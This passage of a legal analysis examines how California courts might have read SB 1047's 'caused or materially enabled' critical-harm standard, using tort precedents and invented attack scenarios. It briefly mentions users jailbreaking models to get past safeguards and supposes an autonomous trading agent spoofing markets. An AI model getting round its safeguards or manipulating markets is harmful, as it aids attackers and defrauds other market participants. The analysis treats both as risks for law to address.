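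The ban on release also changed. In the committee's June summary, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text banned release only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one. The later wording gave developers more room, because whether a model will enable harm depends not only on its capabilities but also on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

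The August amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. The June version of the bill provided for model jury instructions, but the final text did not. The Government Operations Agency was to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm, but the bill did not assign anyone to explain "materially" to juries.

The three versions of the link give different answers in some cases. The table below assumes that the harm is grave enough each time.

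| What the model does | Spring | 20 June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the code for a gang's attack on a power grid | Does not count | Counts, on a literal reading | Does not count |
| Repeats a weapon recipe from a popular textbook | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Combines obscure virology papers into a workable plan for a weapon | Counts | Doubtful | Counts, on the sponsors' reading |
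| Runs a robot that stabs many people without anyone's instruction | Doubtful | Counts | Counts |

The June amendments extended the bill to the robot example, as the committee intended, but also to the tidied-code example. The August amendments excluded the tidied code and still covered the robot. They did not restore the comparison with how difficult the harm would have been without the model, so the required link between model and harm was narrower than in June but probably somewhat broader than in March. A court could have called a model's help material even if the attacker could have got equally good help from a hired expert. The March wording would have excluded that case, because the harm would have been no more difficult without the model.

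### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's main request was to change when the bill would be enforced. On 23 July Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, an Assembly member from Oakland, proposing changes that could win Anthropic's support. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), one was that the bill should focus on holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than on enforcement before any harm.

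The newspaper's paraphrase mentions causing harm but not enabling it, which is not enough to conclude that Anthropic wanted to remove "materially enabled" from the standard. Most attacks with weapons of mass destruction need a human attacker, so a law limited to harms that a model caused by itself would have excluded nearly all of them.

Brookings credited Anthropic with the August amendment on enforcement, which it said significantly weakened the bill by allowing the Attorney General to sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. This overstates the effect of the amendment, which limited fines in roughly this way but not injunctions. Even a fine did not require a critical harm, since a single injury was enough.

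For fines, though, the amendment added a requirement that is not in the definition of critical harm. The violation itself had to have caused harm, unless it posed an imminent threat. Suppose a developer fails to publish its safety protocol, and a terrorist then uses its model to make a weapon. The model may have materially enabled the attack, but the failure to publish probably did not cause the harm, so the state could not fine the developer for it. If the developer had instead skipped a test that would have revealed the danger, the state would have had to show that the results would have led the developer to withhold the model or add an effective safeguard.

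This could have protected a developer even where its model had plainly helped in a material way. The developer would still have had to assess the model before release, which meant predicting how an attacker might use it. But a court considering a fine after an attack might have had the attacker's actual messages to the model.

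## What would a California court have taken "materially enabled" to mean?

Since the bill did not define "materially enabled", a California judge would probably have started with the state's tort law, which has two overlapping tests of causation, the but-for test and the substantial-factor test. The judge might also have concluded that the Legislature wanted a looser standard than causation, because it wrote "caused or materially enabled" rather than just "caused".

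These readings lead to the same result when a model does nearly everything or nearly nothing to bring about the harm, but to different results when it gives real help to someone who might have caused the harm without it.

### But-for cause

Under the but-for test, one thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light is a but-for cause of the injury. The driver's lapsed insurance is not, because the cyclist would have been hurt just as badly if the driver had been insured.

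The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often apply a but-for test to the developer's act, asking whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a group tries for a year to make a nerve agent and succeeds a month after it starts asking a model for help. The model is a but-for cause of the attack if the group would otherwise have given up, but probably not if the group's own chemist was a week away from the answer.

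The but-for test protects developers fairly well against the claim opponents feared most, that any help at all would count. Trivial help is nearly always easy to replace. An attacker who asks a model to translate a manual could have used a free translation website, so the attack would have gone ahead anyway. But the developer avoids liability because there was a substitute, not because the help was small. If an attack depended on one translated sentence that nobody else could supply, the translation would be a but-for cause, and the developer would have to argue that it was not a material one.

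A strict but-for test works badly when several companies sell equally capable models. Suppose an attacker gets his instructions from Company A's model, but would have turned to Company B's if A's had refused. Under the test, A's model made no difference. If he had gone to B first, B could have made the same argument about A. So each company would face less risk of liability if its competitors' models were more dangerous. The spring version of the bill avoided this by comparing the attack with a world without covered models, but the Assembly privacy committee removed that comparison in June.

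### Substantial factor

California has used a somewhat broader test since *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (Lucas, 1991) rejected the standard but-for instruction to juries. A twelve-year-old who could not swim had drowned in a lake after a friend rocked the paddleboard they were sharing and it tipped over. The instruction used the term "proximate cause", and the jury found that the friend's family had been negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. Lucas, then the state's Chief Justice, thought the term had probably misled the jurors. He cited an experiment in which 23 per cent of people misunderstood it, some of them taking it to mean "approximate cause".

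Judges now use a plainer instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), which defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The council's companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), adds that a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor. A developer therefore could not have defended itself merely by pointing out that the terrorist contributed more to the harm than the model did.

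The newer substantial factor test still includes the but-for test. CACI 430 has an optional last sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The Judicial Council of California says a judge may err by leaving that sentence out. The Supreme Court of California has also continued to require but-for cause where it fits. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), it held that clients who blamed a lawyer for losses on a business transaction had to prove that they would have avoided those losses if he had done the work properly.

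The two tests usually give the same answer. Lucas, quoting a leading torts textbook, identified the situations in which they can differ, including when two causes operate independently and either would have been enough. Suppose two members of a terrorist cell each obtain a complete plan for the same attack, one from Company A's model and the other from Company B's, and the cell uses both. Under a strict but-for test, neither model is a cause because the other would have been enough, which is absurd. Under the substantial-factor test, both can be causes. This exception probably doesn't help the state if the cell never used B's model, because a model it might have used is not a cause operating at the same time.

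The tests can also differ where something similar, but not identical, would have happened anyway. This gives the state a more promising argument in the case of the rival models. An attack planned with B's model might have come on another day and killed different people, and a court could have decided that this was not the same harm. The argument would be even stronger if A's model had raised the number of deaths from five to five hundred.

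The textbook's last example is a person who throws a lighted match into a forest fire. His contribution is real and easy to prove, but too small to matter. The same is largely true of a model that repeats what an attacker has already learned from a dozen other sources.

A contribution can be "substantial" without being large. Baxter (1997), in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.*, declined to define the term precisely and said only that an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contribution would not be enough. The plaintiffs were the family of a sheet metal worker who had spent 40 years at a naval shipyard and died of lung cancer. The jury assigned 1.2 per cent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, a maker of asbestos insulation, and 2.5 per cent to the worker, who had smoked. The rest went to other manufacturers and his employers. Owens-Illinois still had to pay about $179,000, so a developer could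 not have counted on a small share of the blame to keep it out of court.

Baxter and Lucas both warned against treating "substantial" as an extra requirement where the defendant's conduct was plainly a but-for cause. A court that read "materially" the same way would have held that the one irreplaceable translation materially enabled the attack. That reading has some support, because California judges had already used "material" and "substantial" together. Lucas quoted an earlier decision that described a cause as "a material element and a substantial factor" in bringing an event about. A developer would have replied that the drafters added "materially" in August to exclude minor help, and that the word would have very little effect if every but-for cause qualified.

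*Rutherford* might have helped the state in another way, though the comparison is not very close. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos fibres had started the cancer, so Baxter required only proof that exposure to the company's product had, in reasonable medical probability, been a substantial factor in contributing to the worker's risk. The Attorney General could have asked for similar leniency if a terrorist had put hundreds of questions to a model and nobody could identify the answer that made the weapon work. But Baxter relaxed the proof because science could not explain how the disease began, whereas an attacker's messages and failed attempts would often show where he was stuck and what got him past it.

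### Something looser than cause

Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. The Attorney General could have argued that a model giving substantial help to a terrorist already "causes" the harm in the legal sense, so "or materially enabled" would be redundant unless it covered something more. On this reading, the phrase would also cover help that made an attack easier, quicker or more likely, even if the attack would have happened anyway. For example, a model that helped a group build a weapon in three months instead of two years would have materially enabled the attack. The Attorney General could also have cited section 7, which required courts to construe the bill liberally.

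The most important of three good replies to this argument is that "enabled" has a use even if it requires as strong a link to the harm as "caused" does. The privacy committee added "caused" for models that act on their own, which leaves "enabled" for models that help a person.

The ordinary meaning of "enable" also points towards a stricter reading. To enable someone to do something is to make them able to do it. Flippers make a swimmer faster, but they don't enable him to swim. Likewise, a model doesn't enable a group to build a weapon it could already build, at least if the model only speeds up the work.

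The third reply concerns the liberal construction clause in Section 7, which directed courts to serve the bill's purposes. Only some of those purposes favoured the state. In the findings, the California Legislature spoke of avoiding "the most severe risks" and also of keeping AI innovation accessible to academic researchers and start-ups. Holding developers responsible for every answer that saved a user time would have served the first aim but somewhat hindered the second.

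Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also supports the developers, since he presented the new wording as a restatement of ordinary tort law. But Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, and California courts usually give a private sponsor's explanation less weight than a legislative committee's analysis.

Judges might also have looked at similar phrases elsewhere, and two are useful. Section 230, the federal shield for websites that the committee had also mentioned, does not protect a site that helped create the unlawful content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a site loses its protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. The flatmate-finding site lost its protection for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, which could break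 housing discrimination law. It kept its protection for an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

On this approach, materiality depends on which part of the wrong the defendant supplied, not on how much work it did. A model that spent a hundred hours formatting a terrorist's documents would not have contributed materially to an attack, but one that supplied the missing step in a weapon's design would have. This fits the combined-software exclusion, under which the model must have "materially contribute[d]" to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The analogy is imperfect because the Section 230 test is for deciding who created content, not who caused an injury.

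The other phrase is "substantial assistance", from the law on aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

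A developer could have used that reasoning, since chatbots are also open to nearly anyone. But the federal statute required the defendant to have helped "knowingly", and SB 1047 had no such requirement. The Supreme Court also stressed that the families had identified no legal duty requiring the companies to remove such users. SB 1047 would have created a duty to take precautions against misuse.

A court would most likely have applied the substantial-factor test, including its but-for sentence in most cases, and used "materially" to exclude minor or incidental help. That is close to what the sponsors wanted. But the looser reading was arguable, and a developer would have had to decide what to release before any judge could rule it out.

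### When someone else commits the crime

Most of the disasters covered by the bill would have involved a criminal who chose to use a model for an attack. Courts have long had to decide when such a choice relieves an earlier, careless person of responsibility. Lawyers call a later act that does so a "superseding cause".

Courts once assumed that an intervening crime always relieved the defendant of liability, but California has abandoned that rule. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of crime. The Council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the equivalent instruction for other kinds of misconduct, requires defendants to prove even more. They must show that the other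 person's conduct was highly unusual, that they had no reason to expect it, and that it caused a different kind of harm from the one their own conduct threatened.

A crime also does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The Judicial Council of California cites *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) for this rule. In that case, a doctor allegedly failed to recognise that a baby girl had been beaten, and sent her home, where she was beaten again. The state's Supreme Court let her sue the doctor. The danger of further abuse was the reason a competent doctor would have reported the case.

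A developer under SB 1047 could hardly have called misuse by terrorists and other criminals unforeseeable, because its duties existed largely because they might misuse its model. Its own safety test records would have made that argument even harder. If it had hired chemists to test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the records would have shown that it had considered that misuse. It also could not have shifted responsibility to its customers through its terms of service, because section 22606 would have made such terms void.

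The defence might still have worked for a very unusual crime. But California law requires only that the general character of the event or harm be foreseeable, not the exact method. A developer that expected attacks on water systems could not have escaped liability just because the attacker chose a dam.

Within the definition of critical harm, "enabled" defeats this defence, though nothing in the committee's analysis or the sponsors' explanations suggests that the drafters chose it for that purpose. The word was left over from the spring version, which concerned capabilities that someone could use to enable a harm. A model enables a weapons attack only because a person then carries it out. If the attacker's crime broke the link between the model and the harm, the clause on weapons would almost never apply. Given *Landeros*, "caused" alone would probably have led to the same result in most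 cases, but "enabled" leaves no serious argument for the defence.

Courts can also decline, for policy reasons, to hold a defendant responsible even if its conduct was a cause in fact. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. Apple had patented a way to lock the app for drivers but had not installed it. A California appeals court dismissed the family's claim, partly because it thought the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. Developers would have cited this case often, but it would have carried less weight under SB 1047 than in an ordinary lawsuit, because the Legislature would already have decided, as a matter of policy, that developers had a duty to prevent misuse.

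### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who argued about SB 1047 often said that a model "made no difference", which could mean that someone could have done the same harm without the model, that the particular attack would have happened without it, or that the information was available elsewhere. The first two differ because a person who could have done the harm without the model might never have done it. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* combines them in a single sentence, which says judges would consider whether the malicious actor "could" have caused the harm anyway, or "would" not have done so without the developer's activities.

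A hypothetical attack shows the difference. A cult of eight people wants to make a chemical weapon. None of them is a chemist. They can afford to hire one, but the two they approach refuse, and the leader drops the plan. Months later, a member asks a covered model about it. The model gives him a recipe, which is also on a popular website he has never visited. When the first batches fail, the cult describes them to the model, which explains how to correct each one. Those corrections are not published anywhere. The cult releases the weapon at a concert and kills 300 people.

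| Comparison | Answer | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone have done this without the model? | Yes, any competent chemist could have | The developer |
| Would this attack have happened without the model? | No, the cult had given up | The state |
| Was the information available elsewhere? | The recipe was, but the corrections were not | Each side in part |

The first comparison is the hardest to apply because the answer depends on who "someone" is. A chemist could have made the weapon, but the cult could not have made it on its own. It might have succeeded if it had asked more chemists. By August, the bill no longer included this comparison, although it remained in Calvin's example of a bad actor who could "just as easily" have built a dangerous model from scratch.

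The second comparison is the but-for test. It depends on evidence about particular people, such as the cult's messages, its spending, and what the leader said when he abandoned the plan. The result can therefore differ for two attackers who ask the same model the same questions. The corrections would be a but-for cause of this cult's attack, but not of an attack by a rival cult that had already hired a chemist.

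The third comparison comes from the public-information exclusion, which removes the recipe from the case but leaves the corrections. A court would then have had to decide whether the corrections alone materially enabled the attack. On these facts they clearly did, since every batch failed without them.

The exclusion for publicly accessible information can clear a developer even when its model was a but-for cause of the harm. If the recipe had worked the first time, the developer would have won, because any ordinary person could have found the recipe and the 300 deaths would therefore not have counted as a critical harm. The model would still have been a but-for cause of those deaths, since the cult had given up and would never have found the website.

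Conversely, suppose the cult had already bought the same corrections from a corrupt laboratory technician and asked the model only to check them. The exclusion would not apply, because the information was still not public. But the developer would probably have won on the but-for test, because the attack would have happened without the model.

### What the Attorney General would have had to prove

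After a disaster, the Attorney General would have sued under section 22606. To win a fine, the state would have had to prove that the developer violated one of its duties and that the violation caused death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. In practice, it would also have had to prove that the model contributed to the harm, because a careless safety test could hardly cause deaths otherwise. This was not formally a separate requirement, since the provision on fines did not require a critical harm.

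#### The breach

Some duties, such as publishing a safety protocol, were either met or not, but most of the important ones depended on reasonable care. Section 22606 listed four factors for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the developer compared with similar ones, and the rigour of its work on risk.

None of these factors depends on the size of the disaster. Even if the cult had killed 300 people by misusing a model, the developer could still have taken reasonable care, if it had tested thoroughly and no competent tester would have found the weakness the cult used. An excellent protocol would have been little help to a company that ignored it. The comparison with competitors would have favoured careful companies, but it would have been hard to make for the first company to train a model much more powerful than any other.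 It was also not conclusive, so a developer could not have excused a poor protocol merely by showing that the rest of the industry had equally poor ones.

#### From the breach to the harm

For the fine, the drafters required a violation that "causes" the harm, without adding "or materially enables". They had used the longer phrase in so many other places that a developer could have argued they chose the stricter word on purpose.

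Section 22606 would also have a court imagine the attack with the model but without the violation, rather than without the model, as in the definition of critical harm. The Judicial Council of California similarly says that "conduct" in the but-for test means the blameworthy act or omission, not everything the defendant did. It cites a case in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and General Motors replied that the crash would have broken them in any car. The court held that the jury should have been instructed on that defence.

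Suppose the developer in the cult's case had skipped a test of whether its model could help amateurs correct failed batches. The state would have had to prove that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard, that the safeguard would have stopped the cult, and that the cult would not have got the same help elsewhere. Even if each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent, though juries don't normally multiply probabilities like this.

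The state would have had to show that the link was more likely than not, so the developer would have won if the probabilities were even. California courts have applied this standard strictly to defendants who failed to prevent someone else's crime. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a woman attacked at an apartment complex relied on expert testimony that better security would have made the crime much less likely. Justice Chin's majority opinion held that this did not prove causation, because nobody could show that better security would have stopped her particular attackers.

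The Attorney General would have had an easier case if the violation had been the release itself. The cult would have had no model to consult if the developer had obeyed the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state would not have needed to prove what a skipped test might have shown. The developer's best remaining argument would have been that the cult would have used a competitor's model.

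The state could also have avoided having to prove a causal link by showing that the violation was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". This would have suited a case where the police found the weapon before the attack. It would have been less convincing if the cult first used the model a year after its release, since few people would call a danger imminent a year in advance.

#### From the model to the harm

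The state would then have needed evidence of what the model told the cult and what the cult did with it. The bill would have helped a little by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to it. Saved conversations would often have been the best evidence for both sides. They might have shown that the cult was stuck until the model explained its mistakes, or that it already knew everything it asked about.

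#### Fines and damages

A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The bill did not make clear how to count violations that led to the same disaster. If a developer skipped a test, left out a safeguard and released the model anyway, the state could have called these three violations and asked for $10 million, $30 million and $30 million, or $70 million in all. The developer would have said these were parts of a single violation. The Legislature capped total fines for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters but set no such cap for developers, which favours the state's way of counting.

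Damages could have been much larger than the fines. Section 22606 set no limit on the damages the state could recover, and the threshold for a critical harm measured in money was $500 million, fifty times the largest fine for a first violation on a $100 million model. The section did not specify whose losses the state could claim. The sponsors described the damages only as redress for harms caused by violations. The state could also have sought punitive damages, for which California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

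Only the Attorney General could have sued under section 22606. But the bill left other laws in place, so people injured in the attack could have sued the developer for negligence. A violation of SB 1047 might have helped them, because California's rules of evidence sometimes let a court presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law. They would still have had to prove that the developer's negligence was a substantial factor in their injuries.

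## Could the standard have reached almost any use of a model?

Critics of SB 1047 feared that a developer would be responsible for whatever people did with its model. Applied to the final text, their argument has four steps:

1. A general-purpose model helps people with almost everything, including, now and then, an attack.
2. Helping someone to do a thing is enabling it.
3. The bill did not define "materially", so the word may not exclude small contributions.
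4. A developer is therefore liable for uses of its model that it could not have foreseen.

Few critics made exactly this argument, because most of them wrote before the drafters added "materially" in August 2024. The third step is largely an argument they could have made about the final bill.

### Which version each critic attacked

In April 2024, when the bill still used the term "hazardous capability", the California Chamber of Commerce was already objecting to liability for other people's misuse and wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead. Dozens of business associations, including the Chamber, called the bill's standards "incredibly vague, broad, impractical", according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. Neither complaint addressed the definition's comparison with a world without covered models.

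The trade group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, argued that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome that could result from anyone using any app built on their model. It borrowed an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center. In it, a skilled hacker with broken English writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email to trick wastewater plant staff into giving up their passwords. Ball compared holding the developer responsible to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang.

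The spring wording probably excluded the email in Ball's example, since the hacker could have asked a friend to correct his English. The final wording excluded it more clearly, because an email is neither a cyberattack that a model carries out nor precise instructions for one. Only the June and July text, which covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model, gave no obvious basis for excluding it.

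Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also criticized the bill's "hazardous capability" designation. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate such applications rather than the motor.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, when the bill's wording was still "caused or enabled". It called the bill "troublingly vague", but its main examples were the definition of artificial intelligence and the phrase "reasonable assurance". It quoted "causing or enabling a critical harm" without objecting to "enabling". Fei-Fei Li came out against the bill in the same period, saying it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model", as Brookings'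 *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts.

Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, four days before the amended text appeared. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, they called the bill's requirements "premature" because no standard safety framework for AI existed. They also warned that the bill could discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, which start-ups and academics find useful.

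Some critics still objected after the August amendments. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the changes "window dressing". In a letter of 27 August, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition granted that the amendments were in good faith but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". That is a fair description of the bill, and no definition of critical harm, however narrow, would have answered the objection.

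In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Ball called the new compliance standards "murky", though he quoted the duty as "causing or enabling" a harm, omitting "materially". Jess Miers, in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* (2024), written after the bill had passed, attacked "hazardous capabilities", a term removed from the bill in June. She also described BERT, an early Google language model, as a covered model, although it was far below the thresholds.

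None of these critics singled out the word "materially". But *my takes on sb 1047*, which supports the bill, says that material contribution is less well established in law than reasonable care.

### How well each step holds

A model does help with nearly everything, and the bill's defenders did not deny it. They replied that very little of what people do ends in a catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill would prohibit the use of a model "only in extreme cases". This restricts which disasters count without restricting the kind of help, so a court could have examined anything the attackers had ever typed into a covered model once a disaster was large enough.

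Brookings gave two replies to Li's objection that developers cannot predict every use of a model. The first was that the bill bound only developers with enormous computing budgets. That answers the concern for budding coders but not for large companies, which cannot predict every use either. The second and better reply was that the bill never required complete foresight. The version Li criticized required "reasonable assurance", which, according to the text, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and the final version required only reasonable care.

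The August amendments made the most difference to the second step, from helping to enabling. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that under the final text a developer was not liable merely because its model was "part of a set of actions that does harm". The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise said the bill covered only marginal risks, meaning those a model added to what was already possible. On either view, Ford would not be liable, because the robbers could have used any other car.

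Ball later drew a comparison with the Macintosh, asking readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for "any major harm accomplished using a computer". SB 1047 was much narrower. Under an equivalent law, a manufacturer would have been liable only if it had breached a duty, and a computer used to type a ransom note would not have materially enabled the kidnapping. Ball also had an objection besides breadth. He accepted that the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with models if they became dangerous enough, but he doubted that they were that dangerous yet and thought lawmakers should wait for evidence.

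The third step is correct that "materially" had no definition, but an undefined word still has a meaning. Mowshowitz thought ordinary law would probably have excluded small contributions anyway, and that the drafters added the word to make this "crystal clear". But the bill's own supporters disagreed about what it meant. Mowshowitz wrote that a model had not materially enabled a harm if the attacker had any alternative means. *my takes on sb 1047* instead asked whether the harm would have happened without the model. It also suggested that a hundredfold cut in an attacker's costs would probably count, even though a rich attacker could have paid the full price. All three readings exclude trivial help, but they disagree about substantial help that the attacker might have found elsewhere.

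Defenders answered the claim that a developer would be liable for uses it could not foresee by pointing to the standard of reasonable care and to the negligence law that already applied. They argued that a careful developer was not at fault for failing to foresee what no reasonable developer would have foreseen. In an example from *my takes on sb 1047*, a developer tests a model thoroughly, and a few years later someone invents a new way to get more out of the model and uses it to make a biological weapon. The developer would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have expected the invention to invalidate its tests.

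Ball feared that the standard would become strict liability in practice, meaning that a company would pay for a harm even if it did nothing wrong. A developer's safety plan was only one of several factors a court would weigh, so even a good plan would not guarantee protection from liability. His fear has some basis, since a jury may find a flaw in almost any plan after hearing about hundreds of deaths. But the state would also have had to connect the flaw to the deaths, which is often harder than finding a flaw.

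Wiener and the sponsors argued that the bill added little because developers were already liable for negligence. Mowshowitz put this to opponents as a dilemma: "Either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal." Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss.

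The firm was partly right. A contract with a user does not stop an injured stranger from suing, so it would not have protected a developer from most claims after a weapons attack. But California's negligence law generally does not let strangers recover purely financial losses, and SB 1047 let the state seek "monetary damages" without saying whether these included such losses. The bill also added fines, required published safety plans and yearly audits, and let a public prosecutor sue before anyone was hurt. The standard of care may have been the same, but a developer that fell below it would have been much more likely to pay. Mowshowitz considered that an advantage of the bill, so his dilemma is slightly oversimplified.

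CalChamber proposed holding the malicious user liable. In practice, a terrorist who survives an attack can be sent to prison but is unlikely to be able to pay $500 million in damages.

### Four invented cases

The table applies the final definition to four disasters. In each one, the model is a covered model.

| What happens | Words that decide it | Is it a critical harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts routine emails for a group that makes a chemical weapon | "Materially enabled" | Almost certainly not |
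| A model gives the makers of a biological weapon troubleshooting advice that is not online | The public-information exclusion | Probably |
| Hackers use a coding assistant to prepare a $600 million attack on a power grid | "Precise instructions" and "damage" | Uncertain |
| A trading agent loses $700 million without committing a crime | The requirement of a crime | No |

#### The emails

In a hypothetical case, a group releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 150 people. Over the previous year, the group used a model to write letters to a landlord, orders for laboratory glassware and an apology for a late payment.

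The weapons clause does not limit the kind of help, and 150 deaths surely count as mass casualties. The public-information exclusion does not apply, because nobody had published these emails. But the word "materially" and the developer-conduct exclusion keep the emails outside the standard, because the group could easily have written them itself. The June and July text lacked both protections, so on a literal reading it would have covered the emails. The objection that summer that the bill covered trivial help was therefore a good one.

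One change to the facts makes the answer less certain. Suppose the only supplier of an essential chemical has twice refused the group's clumsy orders. The group then poses as an invented university laboratory, both to the model, which writes a convincing letter, and to the supplier, which ships the chemical. A court could well find that this letter materially enabled the attack. But thousands of honest laboratories ask for similar letters, and a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still not catch this one. The deaths might then be a critical harm for which the developer was not liable.

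#### The troubleshooting advice

A few people try to grow a dangerous bacterium, but every culture dies. They describe the problem to a model, which identifies the mistake and explains how to fix it. A few dozen specialists know the fix, but none has ever written it down. The group succeeds, and 90 people die.

An ordinary person could not have found this advice, so the public-information exclusion does not apply. The group was stuck until it got the advice, so the model's help was material. Ninety deaths probably count as mass casualties, though the bill set no minimum number.

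The developer could argue that a free model below the thresholds gave the same advice, in which case the exclusion would apply. It could also argue that the group might have hired one of the specialists. A commenter on *my takes on sb 1047* thought a model's help would probably not be material if an unscrupulous expert was easy and affordable to hire. Experts in biological weapons who would do this are presumably rare, but the state might have had to show that this group could not have found one.

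Another commenter thought it unfair to treat a model differently from a human teacher. Free-speech law protects a popular YouTube biology lecturer who helps thousands of students and one poisoner, the commenter argued, so the developer of an equally good model should not be liable either. The objection works for general teaching, but the bill mostly allowed for it, because the exclusion would have covered a model that repeated the public lectures. Troubleshooting is different, since a lecturer who privately told the group why its cultures were dying would expect the police to investigate.

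#### The coding assistant

In a hypothetical attack, professional programmers spend four months writing software to open circuit breakers across a region. A coding assistant completes lines of their code, finds bugs and writes the entire module that sends commands to the breakers. The attack kills nobody but causes $600 million in damage.

The assistant did not conduct the attack, so the state would have to show that it gave precise instructions for one. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message does not meet that test. The breaker module might, if instructions to a machine count as well as instructions to an attacker. Ball thought the courts would have to decide what "precise instructions" meant, which he called "an inherently unpredictable process". He added that users could already get such instructions from nearly any model by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests to get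 past its safeguards. Mowshowitz answered that developers should assume some users will succeed and test their models accordingly. That is sensible advice, but it does not explain what "precise instructions" means.

Mowshowitz also dismissed the argument that hackers can use VSCode, an ordinary program for editing code. He was right, because they could easily use another editor instead. A coding assistant may or may not be as easy to replace, depending on the gang's skills. If its members could have written the breaker module themselves in another two weeks, the assistant saved them time but probably did not materially enable the attack. If none of them understood how the breakers worked, it probably did.

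The amount is also in doubt. If a court decided that more than $100 million of the $600 million was not "damage", the attack would fall below the $500 million threshold. The state might then argue that the attack fell under the open category of "other grave harms", but a court would probably reject that argument, because otherwise any cyberattack that failed the bill's specific test could qualify under the general one.

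#### The trading agent

An investment fund lets an AI agent trade with little supervision. The agent misreads a price feed and loses $700 million in an afternoon.

Human oversight was limited, and the fund lost property worth more than $500 million. But the clause on autonomous conduct also requires behaviour that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it, and an honest mistake is not such a crime. The open category does not cover the loss either, because it concerns public safety and security, which a fund's losses normally don't threaten. Mowshowitz thought that the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed computers around the world, had probably cost more than $500 million. If a covered model had made a similar innocent error, its developer would have had the same defence of honest mistake.

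Now suppose the agent places large orders that it plans to cancel, to move the price before it trades. This is spoofing, a federal crime. But the clause required a crime "specified in the Penal Code", and California's main law against market manipulation is in its Corporations Code. The state would have had to argue that the spoofing was also theft or fraud under the Penal Code, so the clause might not have covered some serious financial crimes.

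### The complaint that the bill let too much out

Some supporters thought the final bill was too weak. *my takes on sb 1047* endorsed it but called reasonable care too low a standard to prevent AI "from killing everyone". Mowshowitz listed similar worries, though he still thought the bill well worth passing. He noted that what most companies do might be reckless but still pass for reasonable. Fines would come only after a disaster or an imminent threat, when it might be too late to withdraw the model and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

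The definition also had gaps. The scale in *my takes on sb 1047* suggests that halving the cost of a weapon would probably not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. That may be true of one terrorist, but a lower price can also increase the overall danger by letting more groups afford the weapon. If a model cuts the cost from $200,000 to $100,000, and five groups could afford the old price while twenty can afford the new one, the model has quadrupled the number of possible attackers. After an attack, a court would know whether the attackers were among the fifteen groups that needed the lower price, but a developer would not know this when deciding whether to release the model.

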